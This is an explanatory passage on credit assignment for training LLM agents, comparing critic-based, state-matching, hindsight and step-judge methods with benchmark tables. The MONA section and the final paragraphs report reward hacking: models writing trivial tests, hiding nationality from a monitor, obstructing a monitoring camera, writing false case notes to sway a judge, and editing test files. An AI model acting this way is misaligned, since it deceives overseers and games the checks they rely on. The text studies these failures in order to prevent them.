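A step's progress score is a better measure of its credit, but estimating progress with rollouts takes a lot of compute. A critic, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from the text of the run so far, takes less.

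Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a critic to give credit to whole turns, where a turn is one tool call with its reasoning, or the final answer. Let V_t be the critic's prediction after step t. The change at each step is

δ_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

with the true reward R in place of V_T at the last step. The advantage of a step also includes later changes, with less and less weight:

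A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back credit travels. Suppose the critic gives the 40-call run a 50% chance of success at the start, and each of the first 37 calls raises that prediction by one percentage point. Call 38 then lowers it from 87% to 7%, call 39 changes nothing, and the run fails. The calls get the following advantages.

| Method | Call 1 | Call 20 | Call 37 | Call 38 (mistake) | Call 39 | Call 40 |
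|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GRPO, discounted at 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.36 | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.86 | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Critic, λ = 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.67 | −0.84 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.07 |

With λ = 0, the mistake gets almost all of the blame, but the result depends entirely on the critic's predictions. With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel and leave R − V_(t−1), so every call up to the mistake gets heavy blame, much as under PURE's minimum-based return. Ren and colleagues use λ = 0.8, which in the example blames the 12 sound calls just before the mistake and gives the first 25 a small positive advantage. This is a reasonable compromise if the cause of a mistake is often a few calls earlier.

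Older critic-based methods, such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), apply the same formula to tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. The formula nominally covers 1 / (1 − λ) steps, so λ = 0.95 covers only 20 tokens, which is often less than one tool call. When the formula is applied to turns, λ = 0.8 covers about five calls. Ren and colleagues found that differences between turns explained a median of 89.5% of the variation in a critic's predictions over 2,048 runs of a search agent. Within each turn, their method then raises the credit of some tokens and lowers that of others, while keeping the turn's average the same.

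They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on search and automation tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent must answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Automation Bench checks the final state of the agent's environment. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 4.3 |
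| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 11.7 |
| Turn-level credit, same for all tokens in a turn | 41.8 | 34.2 | – |
| Full method | 48.1 | 39.5 | 13.3 |

On Automation Bench, PPO alone achieves most of the gain over GRPO, which suggests that having a critic matters more there than this way of using it. On BrowseComp-Plus, assigning credit only to whole turns improves on PPO by just one point. Most of the improvement comes from distinguishing tokens within a turn, which is surprising for a method designed around turns. Values of λ above and below 0.8 did slightly worse, but Ren and colleagues trained only one model per setting.

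A critic takes up memory and training time, and it can't learn to predict success if successes are rare. Its mistakes then become mistakes in the credit assigned to each step. These problems are the main reason that GRPO and its variants don't use a critic.

### Comparing actions from the same state

If several runs pass through the same state, a developer can compare what the agent did there and how each run continued. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built this idea into a method called GiGPO:

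1. The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting point.
2. A program finds all steps, in any of these runs, at which the agent was in an identical state, such as the same page of search results.
3. Each of these steps gets the discounted reward that followed it.
4. The program subtracts the average over the steps taken from that state. It can also divide by their standard deviation.

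The result is a step advantage, which GiGPO adds to the run's GRPO advantage with a fixed weight ω:

A = A_run + ω × A_step

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another run, it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the successful run needs four steps from the results page: wrong item, back, right item, buy. The three actions taken on that page then have discounted rewards of 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right one and 0 for "next page". Subtracting their average gives +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60, respectively.

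The order is correct, but opening the wrong item still earns credit because the agent recovered from it. Without discounting, that click would have the same reward as the click on the right item, since both come from the same successful run.

GiGPO needs no extra runs and no critic, and the comparison adds less than 0.002% to training time. However, the comparison requires states that recur. If a state appears only once, the step taken from it gets only run-level credit. The comparison works in a small shop or a simulated house, where agents often return to the same page or room, but a conversation with a customer rarely reaches exactly the same point twice.

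Even when two steps show the same screen, they can differ in ways that aren't visible, such as whether the customer has agreed to a cancellation. Including the whole history in the state would capture these differences, but then almost no states would recur.

One way around this is to match steps that are similar but not identical. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats two searches as the same step if they retrieve largely the same documents. The agent regularly summarises its progress and cites the earlier turns that mattered most. An agent could game this by citing every turn, so the method checks the citations against the other runs in the group. A turn gets the largest bonus if at least two successful runs cite a matching turn and no failed run does. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method scored 8.5 points higher than the strongest alternative for an 8-billion-parameter model and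 5.6 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Looking back from the outcome

Once a run has succeeded, one can look back and consider how much likelier each action appears, given that outcome. Suppose the policy takes a certain action in 20% of its runs through a state, but in 40% of the runs that go on to succeed. The hindsight ratio is 2:

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

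By Bayes' rule, this equals

ρ = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

If the overall chance of success from this state is 30%, the action raises it to 60%. The ratio therefore also measures progress, as a factor instead of a difference.

The numerator of the first formula is hard to estimate because a language model could write an enormous number of different actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the policy itself to make the estimate. HCAPO adds the successful final state to the prompt and computes the probability the policy now assigns to the action it took. It then divides this value by the average over all steps of the run, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted reward. Finally, it normalises the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

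HCAPO divides by the run's average as a rough substitute for the formula's denominator, and this can reverse the ranking of two steps. In a run with two actions, for example, suppose a routine click has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the policy knows the outcome, so its true ratio is 1. The probability of an unusual search rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the policy knows the outcome, so its true ratio is 2. The average of the two hindsight probabilities is 0.65, so HCAPO's estimates are 1.38 for the click and 0.62 for the search. HCAPO sets negative hindsight credit in successful runs to zero, which prevents a penalty for the search but doesn't give it the credit it deserves.

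The method also does little for the failed run with 40 calls. A step's hindsight value is the ratio multiplied by the reward, so if the reward is 0, every step has a value of 0, and the values don't distinguish call 38 from the calls before it.

Tan and colleagues compared HCAPO with other methods on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. They ran only HCAPO themselves and took the other results from earlier papers, but all the results use the same Qwen2.5 models. The table gives success rates in percent.

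| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (with a critic) | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

Both GiGPO and HCAPO do much better than GRPO, but the table doesn't show which is better. On ALFWorld they differ by less than a point, and HCAPO's results have a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points across training runs. On WebShop, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes higher GiGPO results from the same original paper, 67.4% and 75.2%, probably for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the small model, the critic scored 18 points below GRPO on ALFWorld, but with the larger model it did slightly better than GRPO.

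HCAPO's extra computation takes 8.3% of the training time. HCAPO also shortened runs on WebShop to an average of about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) avoids the extra computation. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the hindsight ratio is the next state's chance of success divided by the current state's. The method merges all runs of a task into a graph of states and estimates these chances from how often the agent took each path and where it led. A failed run can then earn credit for reaching states from which other runs succeeded. On ALFWorld, GraphHCA reached 95.7% with the small model and 96.9% with the larger one, compared with 89.5% and 93.8% for GiGPO. Like GiGPO, it needs states that recur, and its assumption that an action always has the same result fails when a tool returns different results to the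 same call.

The training setup alone can matter as much as the method for assigning credit. In Zhu and colleagues' table, plain GRPO reaches 75.4% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model. This is higher than the 73.8% that Tan and colleagues report for HCAPO, which the table lists unchanged.

### Why step credit needs the outcome too

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* tested the parts of GiGPO's credit separately within a single setup, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

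| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Run-level only | 85.9% |
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Half of each | 93.1% |
| Different mix for each step | 96.9% |
| Different mix, randomly reassigned among steps | 88.5% |

Run-level credit alone comes close to GiGPO's published 86.7%, probably because this study trained for up to 300 updates and chose the best saved version. Mixing in step-level credit still added seven points. The two seem to err in different ways, since run-level credit penalizes sound steps, while step-level credit often relies on comparisons between only a few runs.

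The adaptive version gives step credit more weight when the policy's output was unusually improbable for that run. Such steps are more likely to be real decisions than routine moves. The drop after random reassignment supports this idea, although *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained only one model for its main result.

GiGPO and HCAPO have no credit to distribute when every run in a group fails, because every reward is zero. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled runs from the same small model early in training and found that 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups had no success at all. Yet human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs contained a useful signal, such as a correctly executed operation or measurable progress. Learning from these actions requires a measure of progress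 that doesn't depend on the agent succeeding.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Developers of search agents have such a measure if they know the right answer to each training question. As the agent gathers evidence, that answer should become easier to predict for a language model that reads the agent's notes. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this change in predictability to assign credit to each tool call.

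They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training. After each call, the copy reads the run so far and computes the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens, ℓ_k. It doesn't write or judge anything. The remaining gap after call k is

d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1

and the credit for the next call is

δ = log(d_k / d_(k+1))

Halving the gap gets a credit of 0.69, whatever the gap was at the start. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore gets 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02, although the log-probability changes by the same amount in both cases. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added up, so needless tool calls can't raise the total.

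A search often helps only once the agent opens one of the pages it found. Each call's final credit is therefore a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two calls, with weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If a search leaves the gap unchanged and opening the page halves it, the search gets a credit of 0.23. This look-ahead rewards delayed effects but gives up the exact cancellation. The last few calls also get an extra share of the outcome advantage.

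Tao and colleagues trained all methods in the table on the same questions with the same tools. The figures are percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO, though it had done better on ALFWorld and WebShop. The most likely reason is that search agents seldom return to the same state. TRACE also did better than GRPO on three open-web tests, despite training only on a fixed collection of documents.

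Ren and colleagues report 48.1% on the same benchmark with a 4-billion-parameter model of the same type. Their GRPO baseline scored 39.3%, nine points above TRACE's baseline, so the two setups differ too much to tell whether a critic is better than TRACE.

A moderate look-ahead worked best. Accuracy rose from 30.0% without step credit to 35.6% at the best setting, but fell to 28.9% at the longest look-ahead tested, perhaps because calls then got credit for evidence they had not helped find. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the larger differences mean much.

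TRACE gives step credit a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the outcome. In the 40-call run, each call starts from an outcome advantage of −1. Even a call that completely closed a gap of 5.1 would earn a credit of only 3.9, or 0.79 after weighting, so its total would still be negative. Step credit can therefore only reduce the penalty on a useful call in that run. It matters most when every run in the group fails, because the outcome advantage is then zero and the policy learns only from step credit.

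Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits short answers that are easy to check. A program can be correct in many different ways, so the probability of one particular solution is a poor measure of an agent's progress. The refund agent has no answer to predict, so a developer would have to measure its progress in the order database.

### Training each step on its own score

A developer can also drop the run's result altogether and train each step only on its own score. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, do this for agents that operate websites. In each of ten rounds, the current policy attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and a program saves the situations it encounters. Training then proceeds without the websites:

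1. The policy proposes several possible next actions for a saved situation.
2. A judge sees the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot that marks where the proposed action would click. It gives each proposal a 1 if it would advance the task and a 0 otherwise.
3. GRPO compares the proposals for that situation with one another.

All proposals start from the same situation, so this method doesn't depend on states recurring. It can also learn from failed runs. In the 40-call example, the method would compare the proposals at call 10 only with each other, so the mistake at call 38 would not affect the comparison.

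The table compares the success rates of PRO-CUA and two methods that use only successful runs, all for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. One of the two methods imitates those runs, and the other rewards proposals that match the actions taken in them.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitating successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
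| Matching successful actions | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, PRO-CUA did best on all three tests. Part of its advantage may come from more training data, since the other two methods discard every failed run. When He and colleagues trained with each kind of step reward on the same situations from successful runs, the judge's lead on WebVoyager shrank to about two points. They didn't compare PRO-CUA with GRPO on whole runs, so it's unclear whether training on step scores alone works better than training on the final result.

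The judge's strictness mattered little. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and the small Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, yet the resulting policies reached 36.8% and 36.6%. A judge that is somewhat too lenient on everything raises the scores of all proposals for a situation together, and GRPO removes that shift by subtracting the average. A bias toward one kind of action wouldn't cancel, because a judge that scores confident clicks higher than careful checks would push the policy toward confident clicks in every comparison between the two.

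The bigger risk is that the judge scores actions without access to their results, because nobody carries out the proposed actions. It may give a high score to clicking a button that turns out to delete a draft, and no bad outcome later corrects that score. Adding the outcome back may not help. SeekJudge's per-step variant combined the run's reward with each step's own score and brought no consistent gain.

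### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

He and colleagues train on single steps to save time on live websites. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar restriction for safety. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through a bad strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. Each step may look harmless, so a judge that scores steps one at a time can miss the plan.

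Ordinary reinforcement learning can still discover such a plan, because the later reward flows back to the step that prepared it. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) blocks this flow. At each step, training maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful in advance.

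Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write the program. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary training produced correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance because they all had the same expected output. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were much better. This result held on average over ten training runs of each kind.

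For example, suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training, writing thorough tests leads to a total of 1.6 points and writing trivial ones to 2.0. Under MONA, the program's later results don't affect the reward for writing the tests, so both choices earn 1 point at that step and the overseer's approval can favour the thorough ones.

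In the second task, the same kind of model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve the loan. Nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the text for references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording and use it in the decision. With MONA, it did not. The third task used a small grid world in which the agent was supposed to score with one block. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera that monitored it and then score twice. MONA prevented this too.

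Better forecasts by the overseer gave better policies, although even noisy forecasts could work well. But when approval depended on what happened after an action, the hacking could return. This rules out several step scores that developers use for agents. Rollout labels measure what happens next, and SeekJudge reads the complete run before it scores any step. PRO-CUA's judge is closer to what MONA requires, because it scores a proposal before it is carried out.

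MONA leaves other problems unsolved. If the overseer approves a single bad action, such as a false note in a customer's file, training still reinforces it. The agent still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The method also works only between steps, so an agent that puts its whole plan into one long script can coordinate the parts within a single step.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move at first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored it poorly, and under MONA its later success would not have counted. For this reason, in early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time,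 whose risks they considered limited. They proposed it for future systems with far greater abilities than humans.

### How far credit should travel

How far back credit reaches affects whether an agent learns to prepare. Suppose reading the shop's rules takes the refund agent five extra calls and raises its chance of success from 60% to 75%. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value of reading first is 0.99⁵ × 0.75 = 0.71, compared with 0.60 for acting at once, so the agent should learn to read the rules. At γ = 0.95, the value of reading first falls to 0.58, so acting at once is worth more. If credit is limited to single steps, the agent learns to read the rules only if the judge scores reading higher than acting.

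Like a discount, the critic's λ controls how far credit travels, but it changes only how training estimates a step's effect, not which behaviour is best. If the critic's predictions are right, even λ = 0 gives the correct advantage on average. A good critic would raise its prediction as soon as the agent had read the rules. A poor one might not raise it until the refund went through, and λ = 0.8 would then pass only about a third of that change back to a call five steps earlier.

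How much an agent explores depends on what the credit measures as well as how far it spreads through the run. TRACE rewards calls that find evidence even if the final answer is wrong, and its runs lengthened faster than GRPO's early in training. HCAPO made runs shorter. It favours actions that seem natural once the outcome is known, so a search that found nothing usually gets little credit, even if it was reasonable at the time. Shorter runs are an advantage in a small shop, but they may be a drawback on research questions where most searches fail.

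Carrying credit back over more steps also gives an agent more room to exploit its judge. Suppose the refund agent falsely writes in the case file that the customer has agreed to a cancellation, and several calls later the judge reads the note and approves the cancellation. If the judge's score is also credited to earlier calls, training reinforces the false note. More precise credit could make this worse, because a critic that has learned to predict the judge's scores would raise its prediction as soon as the agent wrote the note. GRPO would give every call in the run the same reward, so the agent would learn the trick more slowly.

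A developer could therefore count the result of an order database check toward every step of the run, but count each of the judge's scores only toward the step it describes. The agent would still learn to take early steps that lead to a successful refund, but not early steps that sway the judge's later scores. This approach protects only the judge's scores. If an agent can alter what the final check is based on, for example by editing the test files in a programming task, training still rewards every step that helped.
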